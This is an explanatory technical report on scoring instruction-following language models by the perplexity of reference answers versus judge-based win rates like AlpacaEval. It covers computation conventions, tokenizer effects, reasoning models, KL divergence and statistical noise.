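# Scoring instruction-following models by the perplexity of reference answers or by judged win rates

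## Two ways to score answers to the same prompts

An instruction-following model, such as ChatGPT, is a language model trained to answer a user's request rather than continue a text. Developers who change such a model want to know whether its answers improved. They can measure this with a fixed list of prompts in two quite different ways.

One way to score a model is to measure the probability it assigns to reference answers, which a person or a strong model writes for each prompt before the test. The usual measure is perplexity, which falls as the probability rises. Evaluators who want higher scores to be better report negative perplexity.

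The other way is to have the tested model write its own answers. A second language model, the judge, compares each answer with a baseline answer that a fixed competitor gave to the same prompt. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer, or the average probability that it does. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from a Stanford group, works this way.

### How a language model writes and scores text

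A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, is the product of these next-token probabilities. For an answer y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

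To produce an answer by sampling, the software draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software takes the top token each time. At higher settings, the same prompt can yield a different answer on every run.

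To score an existing answer, the software feeds the prompt and the answer to the model and, without sampling, reads off the probability the model gave each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is extremely small for a long text, so people add their logarithms instead and call the sum the log-likelihood. Lambert notes that sampling adds randomness to an evaluation, whereas log-probabilities stay the same from run to run, apart from small numerical differences.

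Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token. If an answer has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the whole answer has a probability of 1/64. Its log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, is about −4.16, or −1.04 per token, so its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83. A model choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity, and one that predicted each token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Reference perplexity is perplexity computed on reference answers.

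Evaluators have long used log-likelihoods to score multiple-choice tests. They check whether the model gives the correct letter a higher probability than the others, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Lambert reports that this is more common for models fresh from pretraining, which have not yet learned a question-and-answer format. Evaluators of finished chat models usually have them generate an answer and check that. Reference perplexity applies log-likelihood scoring to finished chat models and to whole free-form answers.

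### Training a model to answer

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with example answers, wrap them in a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and train the model to predict the answers token by token. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, as in pretraining, but developers mask the prompt out of it so that the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions.

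Stanford CRFM made *Alpaca* (2023), the model that gave AlpacaEval its name, by fine-tuning the existing language model LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. People wrote only the 175 pairs of instructions and outputs used as the seed for those demonstrations.

Preference tuning works on whole answers. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Both methods give the model examples of what to avoid, which plain supervised fine-tuning does not.

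Supervised fine-tuning lowers perplexity on the training answers, and reference perplexity measures the same quantity on test answers. Preference tuning pushes a model towards answers that win comparisons, and a win rate counts such wins. So a developer who picks one of the scores has probably favoured one kind of training before running any test.

### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

A program can check the answer to a sum against a key, but most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a weekend activity when the stored answer is about sport. Dinner with friends is a good suggestion, yet it shares almost no words with the stored answer. Exact matching would mark it wrong, and softer measures such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases, would give it a very low score.

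Open-ended requests, which have many valid answers, are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the newer GPT-4o to sort short English queries that real users had sent to GPT-4. It classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The exact ratio depends on GPT-4o's sorting and on the limit of 200 characters per query, but a large majority would probably still be open-ended with a different filter.

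People also disagree about which of two acceptable answers is better. One example in *HELM Instruct* is a question about smelly gym shoes, with one reply of two sentences and another that gives seven tips. Some readers want the tips and others prefer the short reply. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended queries, the votes often split. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the disagreement across eleven kinds of task, with four annotators per pair. A single annotator's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0% of the time. The figure was 62.6% for brainstorming and 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data, where a reader can check the answer. No automatic score can be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with one another.

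Matching against a stored answer can still be useful. Lyu and colleagues also tried a crude rule that chooses whichever answer overlaps more with a human-written one. It agreed with the annotators 60.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice and 59.4% for GPT-4 judging without the human answer. The rule did well on questions about a supplied passage (70.3%) and poorly on brainstorming (52.4%), as expected if overlap fails mainly where good answers vary.

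A prompt can have many good answers, and reference perplexity and win rates handle this differently. Reference perplexity is based on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, so a model that spreads its probability over many good answers still gets credit for the share on the reference, even if it would seldom write that answer itself. A win rate needs no answer key because a judge decides which answer is better.

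### The AlpacaEval prompts and their stored answers

The AlpacaEval prompts come from an earlier project, a simulator for research on preference tuning that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built because human feedback was slow and expensive. Paying crowd-workers to compare one model's answers with a baseline on the full prompt set cost them $242 each time. They wanted prompts like those that people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, but for privacy reasons they did not release the demo data. Instead they combined five open test sets so that the mixture would behave like the demo:

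| Source of the prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, a set of manually curated instructions | 252 |
| Open Assistant, a dialogue dataset | 188 |
| Koala, a chatbot's own test set | 156 |
| Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness | 129 |
| Vicuna, another chatbot's own test set | 80 |
| Total | 805 |

*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned the mixture of 805 prompts into a public benchmark and reports that win rates on it correlate with win rates on the real demo instructions, with an R² of 0.97. A run of the benchmark's current version takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

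These prompts are short and mostly easy. They average about 165 characters and range from 12 to 1,917, according to the *alpaca eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. The older *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page acknowledges that the set "consists mainly of simple instructions". Lambert places AlpacaEval in an early phase of evaluation that focused on chat, before attention moved to hard reasoning and tool use. The set's age matters less for comparing two scoring methods, because the prompts are still ordinary requests with many acceptable answers.

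Each prompt comes with a stored answer. In version 1, the answers came from text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had also supplied Alpaca's training data. Version 2, from January 2024, replaced them with answers from a far stronger model, GPT-4 Preview (11/06), which the project's files also call GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca 7B's win rate was 26.5% in version 1 and 2.6% in version 2, but the judge changed too, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the stronger opponent.

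Li and colleagues call the stored answers "reference outputs", but they use them only as opponents and don't instruct the judge to reward resemblance to them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, accordingly count the benchmark among the "reference-free" methods. This report calls the stored answers baseline answers, and calls them reference answers only when somebody computes a model's perplexity on them. The standard AlpacaEval leaderboard does not do this, but it would be easy to do because the prompts and the stored answers are public.

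Models wrote both sets of stored answers. A low perplexity on them shows that the tested model predicts OpenAI's 2023 prose well, but not that it would predict a careful human writer equally well. Human references have to come from other datasets. Lyu and colleagues took most of theirs from No Robots, a collection of human-written instructions and answers, and hired experts to write instructions and answers for three kinds of task involving scientific text. Those answers belong to different prompts, so a fair comparison of the two scores would require either judging answers to the new prompts as well or having people write 805 answers to the original prompts.

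### One prompt through both procedures

One published AlpacaEval record contains the question "How did US states get their names?" The stored answer, from GPT-4 Preview, begins with "The names of U.S. states are derived from a variety of languages" and continues with a list with bold headings. The answer from the tested model, an earlier GPT-4, begins with "The names of the 50 U.S. states come from a variety of sources" and continues with a numbered list.

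For the win rate, the judge received the question and both answers, and preferred the stored one. Its explanation cited the extra detail, bold headings and wider range of examples, and described GPT-4's answer as accurate but less comprehensive. GPT-4 therefore received no credit for this prompt. The win rate is the average of these verdicts over all 805 prompts. Version 1 recorded each verdict as a win or a loss, while the standard version 2 judge gives a probability of preferring the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues later added a correction for answer length.

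Reference perplexity does not use GPT-4's own answer. The evaluator feeds in the question followed by the stored answer, and records the probability the tested model assigns to each token of that answer. In practice, this requires a model that gives access to these probabilities, and Lyu and colleagues had to leave out cases where OpenAI's models did not. A model that favors GPT-4's wording would score well on the first three words and then lose a little, because the stored answer continues with "U.S." where GPT-4 wrote "the 50". The loss does not compound, because at every later step the model receives the stored answer up to that point, whatever it would have written itself, and predicts only the next token.

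Further on, the stored answer traces Alabama to a Choctaw phrase for "thicket clearers", while GPT-4's answer has "plant gatherers". A model that gives the second meaning more probability would have a higher perplexity on the stored answer, whichever derivation is right. The judge's explanation does not mention the discrepancy. The bold headings affect both scores. Their formatting marks are extra tokens to predict when measuring perplexity, and a model that normally writes plain paragraphs would give them a low probability. In the win-rate comparison, the judge counted the headings in the stored answer's favour.

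The stored answer is both a text to predict and an opponent to beat, and a model could be good at one task and poor at the other. A small model fine-tuned on GPT-4 Preview's answers might predict the stored text closely and still lose nearly every comparison with it, while a better writer with a different style might win often but assign the stored text a low probability. How often this happens in practice, and whether better models mostly improve on both scores together, are empirical questions. Lyu and colleagues give an early reason to doubt that the scores agree. They used the perplexity of a human-written answer to pick the better of two models on each prompt, and these choices matched people's preferences barely more often than random ones. However, that was a test on single prompts, and an average over hundreds of them may rank models more sensibly. The question is whether the two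 scores measure the same thing and, if not, what each one measures.

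## How reference perplexity is computed

An evaluator computes a model's reference perplexity in seven steps:

1. Wrap the prompt in the model's chat template, the fixed format of markers the model saw during fine-tuning. Stop after the marker that opens the model's turn.
2. Append the reference answer and, usually, the token that ends a turn.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token.
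4. Mask the template and the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count.
5. Look up the probability the model gave each answer token, and take its logarithm.
6. Average the logarithms, reverse the sign and exponentiate. This gives the perplexity of one answer.
7. Repeat for every prompt and combine the results. For negative perplexity, put a minus sign in front.

For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, the formula is:

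PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)] )

Engineers call this way of scoring a supplied text "teacher forcing". The developers of the open language model Olmo 3 use the term "masked perplexity", after the mask in step 4.

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01. Its natural logarithm is −4.61, or −1.15 per token, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16, and the negative perplexity is −3.16. The total loss is 6.64 bits in base-2 logarithms. If the answer is 20 bytes long, the loss is 0.33 bits per byte.

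The last token accounts for half of the loss, since 0.1 is the square root of 0.01. The loss is just as uneven in real answers. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, studied a score that uses token probabilities to estimate how much a person contributed to an AI-assisted text. They added eight made-up identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to news articles of about 200 words. When Llama-3.1-8B scored the resulting articles without the prompt, the eight strings accounted for about half of the total loss. An odd name or number in a reference answer can therefore add more to the loss than several sentences of ordinary prose, whether or not it matters to the user.

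### The template, the first token and the last

Two evaluators can follow these steps with the same model and answers and still get different numbers. Amin and colleagues describe their conventions in unusual detail, and most of them also apply to reference perplexity. They used each model's native chat template, with the system message "You are a helpful assistant." and any optional thinking mode switched off. They appended the answer and an end-of-sequence token, masked everything before the answer, and summed the negative log-likelihoods of the remaining tokens.

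The template matters because fine-tuning trained the model to answer in that format. Without the markers, the model may treat the reference as part of a web page or forum thread and give its opening words a very different probability. Duplicating markers is also a mistake. Some software inserts special tokens automatically, and Amin and colleagues had to switch this off for GLM-5.2 because its template already contained them.

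An evaluator can easily drop the first answer token from the score by mistake. A model's output at one position is its prediction for the next, so the prediction for the first answer token is at the last position of the template. Masking that position along with the rest of the template removes the token from the score. In the example, this would leave probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, and the perplexity would rise from 3.16 to 3.68. The first token's probability also depends on style, because a model that habitually opens with "Certainly!" will give a low probability to an answer that starts with "The".

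Evaluators must choose whether to count the end token. Without it, the formula gives the probability that an answer begins with the reference text, however it continues. Counting the end token adds a larger loss for a model that would have kept writing. If the model in the example gives the end token a probability of 0.5, the total loss rises but the perplexity falls to 2.89, because the end token was easier to predict than the average token. At a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would rise to 3.98.

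An evaluator can also score only part of the reference text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure factual knowledge, places verified answers in a short natural sentence and computes the loss only over the answers. This method is related to reference perplexity and again uses the native template with reasoning disabled. In all four models tested, perplexity tended to be lowest on questions where the model's own written answer was completely right and highest where it failed. However, short facts leave much less room for different wording than a typical chatbot request does.

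Scores can vary slightly between runs even when every convention is fixed. Amin and colleagues scored identical texts repeatedly through a hosted copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their contribution score has a maximum of 100 points, and its standard deviation across repeats was 0.65 points on average and 1.29 at worst. They advise against interpreting differences of a point or less. These figures don't translate directly into perplexity, but an evaluator who uses a hosted model should score some answers twice before drawing conclusions from a small gap.

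### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Perplexity is an average per token, and different models' tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a second model also gives the example answer a probability of 0.01, but its tokenizer produces eight tokens instead of four. Its perplexity is 1.78 rather than 3.16, although both models predicted the answer equally well. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the text is in a script absent from the model's training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into pieces as small as single bytes, and the larger number of tokens lowers the perplexity.

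Bits per byte solves this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text itself. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the usual loss, which is in natural logarithms:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (average loss per token ÷ ln 2)

The byte count uses UTF-8, the standard text encoding, in which an unaccented English letter takes one byte. Both models in the example get 0.33 bits per byte. *Apples to Apples?* points out that the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another, which makes bits per byte a poor way to compare languages. This isn't a problem when two models predict the same reference answers, because both have the same byte count.

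Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this using untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits to predict but there are fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

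This objection has limited force when ranking finished chat models. People use a model together with its tokenizer, and on a fixed set of answers, bits per byte correctly ranks these model-tokenizer pairs by the total probability they assign to the text. Bits per byte is misleading, however, for comparing how much the models learned.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also measured bits per byte on four benchmarks for 85 trained versions of one network, which saw the same documents but used different tokenizers. For the three benchmarks in mathematics and code, they scored each problem followed by its reference answer. Versions with fewer bits per byte did slightly better on those tests, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.30. On a grammar test the correlation was +0.02. The correlations are weak partly because of noise, since the tokenizer changed the benchmark scores by little more than a repeated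 run would have. But the grammar test had the least noise and also the weakest correlation, so noise is probably not the whole explanation. A small gap in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

### Averaging over prompts

With 805 prompts there are 805 perplexities to combine, and the method can decide which model wins. Take two models and two reference answers:

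| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the short answer | 3 | 11 |
| Perplexity on the long answer | 27 | 11 |
| Arithmetic mean | 15 | 11 |
| Geometric mean | 9 | 11 |
| Average over all tokens, if the long answer has three times as many | 15.6 | 11 |

Model B has the lower arithmetic mean, and model A has the lower geometric mean. An evaluator computes the geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the perplexities and exponentiating the result. A fall from 27 to 9 then counts the same as a fall from 9 to 3, since both divide the perplexity by three. The arithmetic mean gives far more weight to the answers with the highest perplexity, so a few unusual references can determine the ranking.

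The last row averages over the tokens of all the answers together, which gives long answers more weight and puts model B ahead again. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines both a per-token average like this one and a per-answer average, which weights every answer equally. *Blind Men and the Elephant* reports a geometric mean over questions.

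An evaluator can average the loss over all tokens at once or over each answer first. Both methods are valid, but the per-answer average matches a win rate better because a win rate also counts every prompt once. Bits per byte can likewise be computed from the total bits and bytes or for each answer first. The choice may affect the ranking, so the evaluator should make it before seeing any results.

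A mean also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Amin and colleagues resampled their texts 10,000 times, keeping each text's scores together. The same method works for comparing two models on the same prompts. Some references are hard for every model, so the difference between the models on each prompt usually varies less than either model's score.

### Getting the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can read all of its probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet decide what to return, and they have become less generous. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main commercial models offer, up to those released in March 2026:

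| Model | Released | Returns log-probabilities | Alternatives shown per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | In some configurations | Up to 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | No | – |
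| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Smaller providers do not offer log-probabilities much more often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 model endpoints that answered a request, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

A "yes" in the table is not enough for reference perplexity, because commercial interfaces typically return log-probabilities for tokens the model generates, and reference perplexity needs them for text the evaluator supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) ran into this problem with closed models, so its experiments instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a yes-or-no question about a proposed action and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". That check was useful, but it does not measure reference perplexity.

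In principle, an evaluator could rebuild the score one token at a time by supplying the reference up to that point, requesting a single token and finding the reference's next token among the listed alternatives. An answer of 400 tokens would take 400 requests, and the interface would have to let the model continue a half-finished answer. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, also note that such short lists suffice for ranking multiple-choice options but not for perplexity. A token with a probability of 0.1 will always be among the top 20, because at most nine others can be as likely, but it may be missing from the top five. The evaluator then knows only that its probability was no higher than that of the fifth token. The tokens most likely to be missing are the improbable ones, which contribute most to the loss.

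Reference perplexity has to be computed with the model under test. In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) could not compute perplexities for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they used those of LLaMA3.1-70B instead. This worked well enough for shortening the worked examples in a prompt, but an evaluator who did the same would be measuring LLaMA rather than the GPT models.

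Evaluators have good tools for scoring reference answers with models whose weights are public. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, among those that can return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the output. An evaluator can therefore put the reference in the prompt and compute its score from the returned log-probabilities. Amin and colleagues obtained such scores from hosted copies of three open-weight models, among them GLM-5.2. They checked every returned token against a fixed copy of the tokenizer and discarded the one new token that the service had to generate.

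In practice, reference perplexity can be computed only for open-weight models or by developers testing their own models. A win rate requires only the text of the answers, so it can also be computed for the commercial models that most people use.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a chain of reasoning, which the user may never see, before they answer. This reasoning changes how probable the answer is. If the evaluator places the reference where the model would normally start its reasoning, the model will assign the reference's first tokens a tiny probability for reasons unrelated to the answer's content.

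The correct probability takes every possible chain of reasoning z into account, weighted by how likely the model is to produce it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over all z

There are far too many possible chains to compute this sum exactly, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. The evaluator has the model write N chains of reasoning for the prompt, appends the reference answer to each, and computes the probability the model assigns to the answer in each case. The average of these N probabilities estimates p(y | x), and the logarithm of that average goes into the perplexity formula. The model still doesn't have to write any answers, but the score now has sampling noise because the reasoning is sampled. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used one chain per prompt for routine measurements during training and 32 for more precise measurements, which they ran less often.

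The result depends on whether the evaluator averages across chains before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose half of a model's chains lead it to give a short reference answer a probability of 0.5, and the other half 0.02. The true probability is the average, 0.26. Averaging the logarithms instead corresponds to a probability of only 0.1, because the low probabilities pull the average logarithm down more than the high ones raise it.

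*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the average logarithm of the answer's probability across reasoning chains is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the average probability. The two are equal only if every chain gives the answer the same probability. Otherwise, the gap depends on how far the model's usual reasoning differs from the reasoning that would best explain the reference answer.

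Taking the average before the logarithm reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With one sample, the expected result in the example is still log 0.1. With two, the expected logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.16, and that probability approaches 0.26 as the number of samples grows. Tang and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the bound never gets looser as samples are added and, under certain conditions, converges on the true value. A particular estimate can still be too high, as it would be here if both samples were good chains, but the estimated logarithm is too low on average.

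Long answers make the total harder to estimate. If one chain makes each of 400 tokens 5% more probable than another chain does, the whole answer becomes about 300 million times more probable. The best chain in the sample dominates the average, so the estimate depends on whether the sample includes a good one. Perplexity divides the logarithm by the number of tokens, so the two chains give perplexities that differ by only about 5%. An error of this size is tolerable when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could hide the difference between two versions of the same model. The error also tends to be larger for a model whose reasoning varies more between attempts, so using the same number of samples for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison.

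The simpler solution is to turn the reasoning off, as Amin and colleagues and *Blind Men and the Elephant* did. A single pass then gives an exact score again, but for a version of the model that people may not be using. This also requires a model whose reasoning can be turned off. Neither method works for a commercial model that always reasons and hides the reasoning text.

### Other scores called perplexity

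Researchers use the same formula for two other measurements, and a paper that reports "perplexity" may mean any of the three.

| | Who wrote the text | Whose probabilities | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference perplexity | A person or a strong model, before the test | The tested model's | The tested model predicts the references well |
| Generative perplexity | The tested model | Another, fixed model's | The tested model writes text that the other model finds predictable |
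| Perplexity of training data | Whoever wrote the data | Usually those of the model to be trained | The data are easy for that model to predict |

Generative perplexity is common in research on models that don't produce text one token at a time, because the probabilities these models assign to text are often impossible to compute. *K-Forcing* (2026), which tests a method for generating several tokens at once, scored completions with the much older GPT-2 Large and also had a judge compare them in pairs.

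This kind of perplexity resembles a win rate in that the tested model writes the text, but it is much easier to game. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) wrote a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, in order of frequency, over and over. The output is gibberish and is identical every time. Its perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 19.6, compared with 20.7 for the output of Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real text from the collection. The lowest possible perplexity comes from always repeating the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Neither method would work on reference perplexity, because a program that always produces the same text gives every other text a probability of zero, so its reference perplexity would be infinite.

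Developers compute the perplexity of training data to choose or edit examples. In one method, Cui and colleagues remove one reasoning step at a time from worked solutions intended for fine-tuning. If the perplexity of the remaining text stays low, they treat the step as dispensable and either delete it or merge it into a neighbouring one. This method uses a fixed model to compare different texts. Reference perplexity can rank models because it is computed for each model on the same text.

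## What reference perplexity estimates

A writer could answer the same prompt in different ways, and so could a language model. Someone who suggests a cat as a pet today might have suggested a dog yesterday. The target distribution is the range of answers the writer might give, with their probabilities. Reference perplexity estimates how closely the tested model's distribution matches the target distribution.

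### Entropy and KL divergence

Let w(y | x) be the probability that the writer gives answer y to prompt x, and let p(y | x), as before, be the probability the tested model assigns to that answer. If the reference is a random draw from w, the model's expected loss is the average of −log p over all possible answers, weighted by how often the writer gives them. Statisticians call this the cross-entropy:

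cross-entropy = Σ w(y | x) × (−log p(y | x)), summed over all answers y

Since −log p equals −log w + log(w/p), the sum splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = Σ w × (−log w) + Σ w × log(w/p)

The first part is the entropy of the target distribution, which measures how unpredictable the writer's answers are and does not depend on the tested model. The second part is the forward KL divergence from the target to the model, which is the extra loss from predicting the writer's answers with the model instead of the target distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

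Suppose a writer suggests a cat 75% of the time and a dog 25% of the time, and each answer is a single token. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.75, dog 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Cat 0.50, dog 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 3.19 |

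The model that matches the writer gets the best possible score. The third model nearly always gives the writer's favourite answer, yet it scores worse than a coin toss. It would still do so even if cats were the better suggestion for every user. A model that improves on the writer departs from the target distribution, so its expected score is worse than a perfect imitator's.

Other scores also reward matching. But Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the logarithm is the only score, apart from changes of scale, that depends solely on the probability of the answer that appeared and is best, on average, only for a perfect match. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the probabilities the model gave to other answers the writer might have written.

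The identity holds exactly for the total loss on an answer. Dividing the loss on all references by their total number of tokens only rescales it, but averaging within each answer first shifts the optimum towards short answers. For example, if a writer is equally likely to give a particular 100-token answer or a particular 400-token one, the model with the best expected score gives the short answer a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is only about 0.1% lower than that of a model that matches the writer's probabilities, a difference that rarely matters in a comparison.

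### The unknown floor

Even a model that perfectly matched the distribution of a human writer's answers would have a loss equal to that distribution's entropy, and nobody knows what that entropy is. A good model's loss gives an upper bound on it, and better models keep lowering the bound.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four open models to measure how well earlier text predicts the next character. On a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling slowly with about 10,000 characters of context. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, but models trained in similar ways on similar text could miss the same patterns. Poems had a higher loss, which seemed to level off as context grew. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether genres differ because some are harder to predict or because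 of the models' training data. An evaluator therefore can't look up a standard entropy for English and subtract it from a model's loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the KL divergence can be measured when the references were written by a language model whose probabilities are available. The evaluator can record the log-probability of each answer under the model that wrote it, and the average negative log-probability estimates the entropy. If that model wrote at a temperature of zero, it has only one answer to each prompt, so the entropy is zero and the lowest possible perplexity is 1.

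We can't call a perplexity of 5 good or bad without knowing the floor. We can still compare two models' scores on the same references, because the entropy is, as Franca and Tong put it, a constant that all the candidates share, and it cancels out. If one model has a perplexity of 5 and another has 4, their KL divergences differ by ln(5/4), or 0.22 nats per token.

The difference alone doesn't show how much of the remaining error the better model has removed. Moving from a perplexity of 5 to 4 would close 63% of the gap in log-perplexity if the lowest possible perplexity were 3.5, but only 24% if it were 2. Comparing scores across different sets of references is even less reliable, because the entropies differ and no longer cancel. A model may have a lower perplexity on recipes than on poems just because recipes are more predictable.

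### One reference per prompt

Most datasets have one reference per prompt, so the evaluator sees a single draw from the target distribution for each prompt. In the pet example, the third model has a loss of 0.01 if the writer suggested a cat and 4.61 if the writer suggested a dog. Neither is close to its expected loss of 1.16. Over many prompts, though, the high and low losses balance out, and the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss if the references are typical of what the writer would give. The perplexity is slightly too high on average, because exponentiating enlarges overestimates more than underestimates, but this bias shrinks as prompts are added.

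Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n prompts into two parts:

variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) ÷ n

The second part is the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Reference perplexity avoids this noise if the model doesn't reason first, but the reference writer's choice of answer adds noise of the same kind. Collecting K references per prompt divides the second part by K. But with a fixed budget for writing references, new prompts help more than second answers to old ones, because they reduce both parts.

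Comparing two models prompt by prompt helps more, because it removes the difficulty they share:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose each model's log-perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 805 prompts, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, a gap in perplexity must be about 5% to be statistically significant at the usual level. With pairing, 1.5% is enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found similar gains on a coding test with 164 questions. Two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points without pairing, by 8 with it, and by only 2 to 4 when the evaluator also averaged several attempts per question.

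More data can therefore make the estimate as precise as needed, but the score still estimates the forward KL divergence, which is an odd measure of how good a model's answers are.

### Missing answers and bad answers

The forward KL divergence averages over the writer's answers, not the model's. It rises sharply if the model gives almost no probability to something the writer might say, but probability on terrible answers raises it only by leaving less for good ones.

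Suppose two models each match the writer except for one flaw. The first assigns a probability of one in a billion to an answer that the writer gives 10% of the time, so its KL divergence is 1.75 nats. The second writes gibberish half the time, which halves the probability of every real answer and gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The second model scores better, although its users would notice the gibberish almost at once and the first model's users might never notice the missing answer.

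Perplexity penalizes omissions without limit. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) notes that a perfect model's perplexity becomes infinite if it loses the ability to produce a single test sentence. Language models normally avoid this because they give every token in the vocabulary some probability. But chatbot software often removes unlikely tokens before sampling, which could give a reference answer a probability of zero. Evaluators therefore score references with the full distribution, which may differ from the one that produces users' answers.

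Spreading probability over unlikely tokens raises perplexity only a little by comparison. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that puts 3% of its probability on implausible tokens at each step. If the other 97% matches the writer's distribution, perplexity rises by about 3%, say from 5.00 to 5.15. But a 500-token answer sampled from this model would contain about 15 implausible tokens, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a million. Truncation would remove most of these tokens, so in this case the chatbot's answers might be much better than answers sampled from the model's full distribution.

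When a model samples, it continues its own text, so one mistake changes the context for everything after it and can lead to more mistakes. Reference perplexity also does not measure this accumulation of errors, because the evaluator supplies the writer's text at every step. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows this both mathematically and in experiments.

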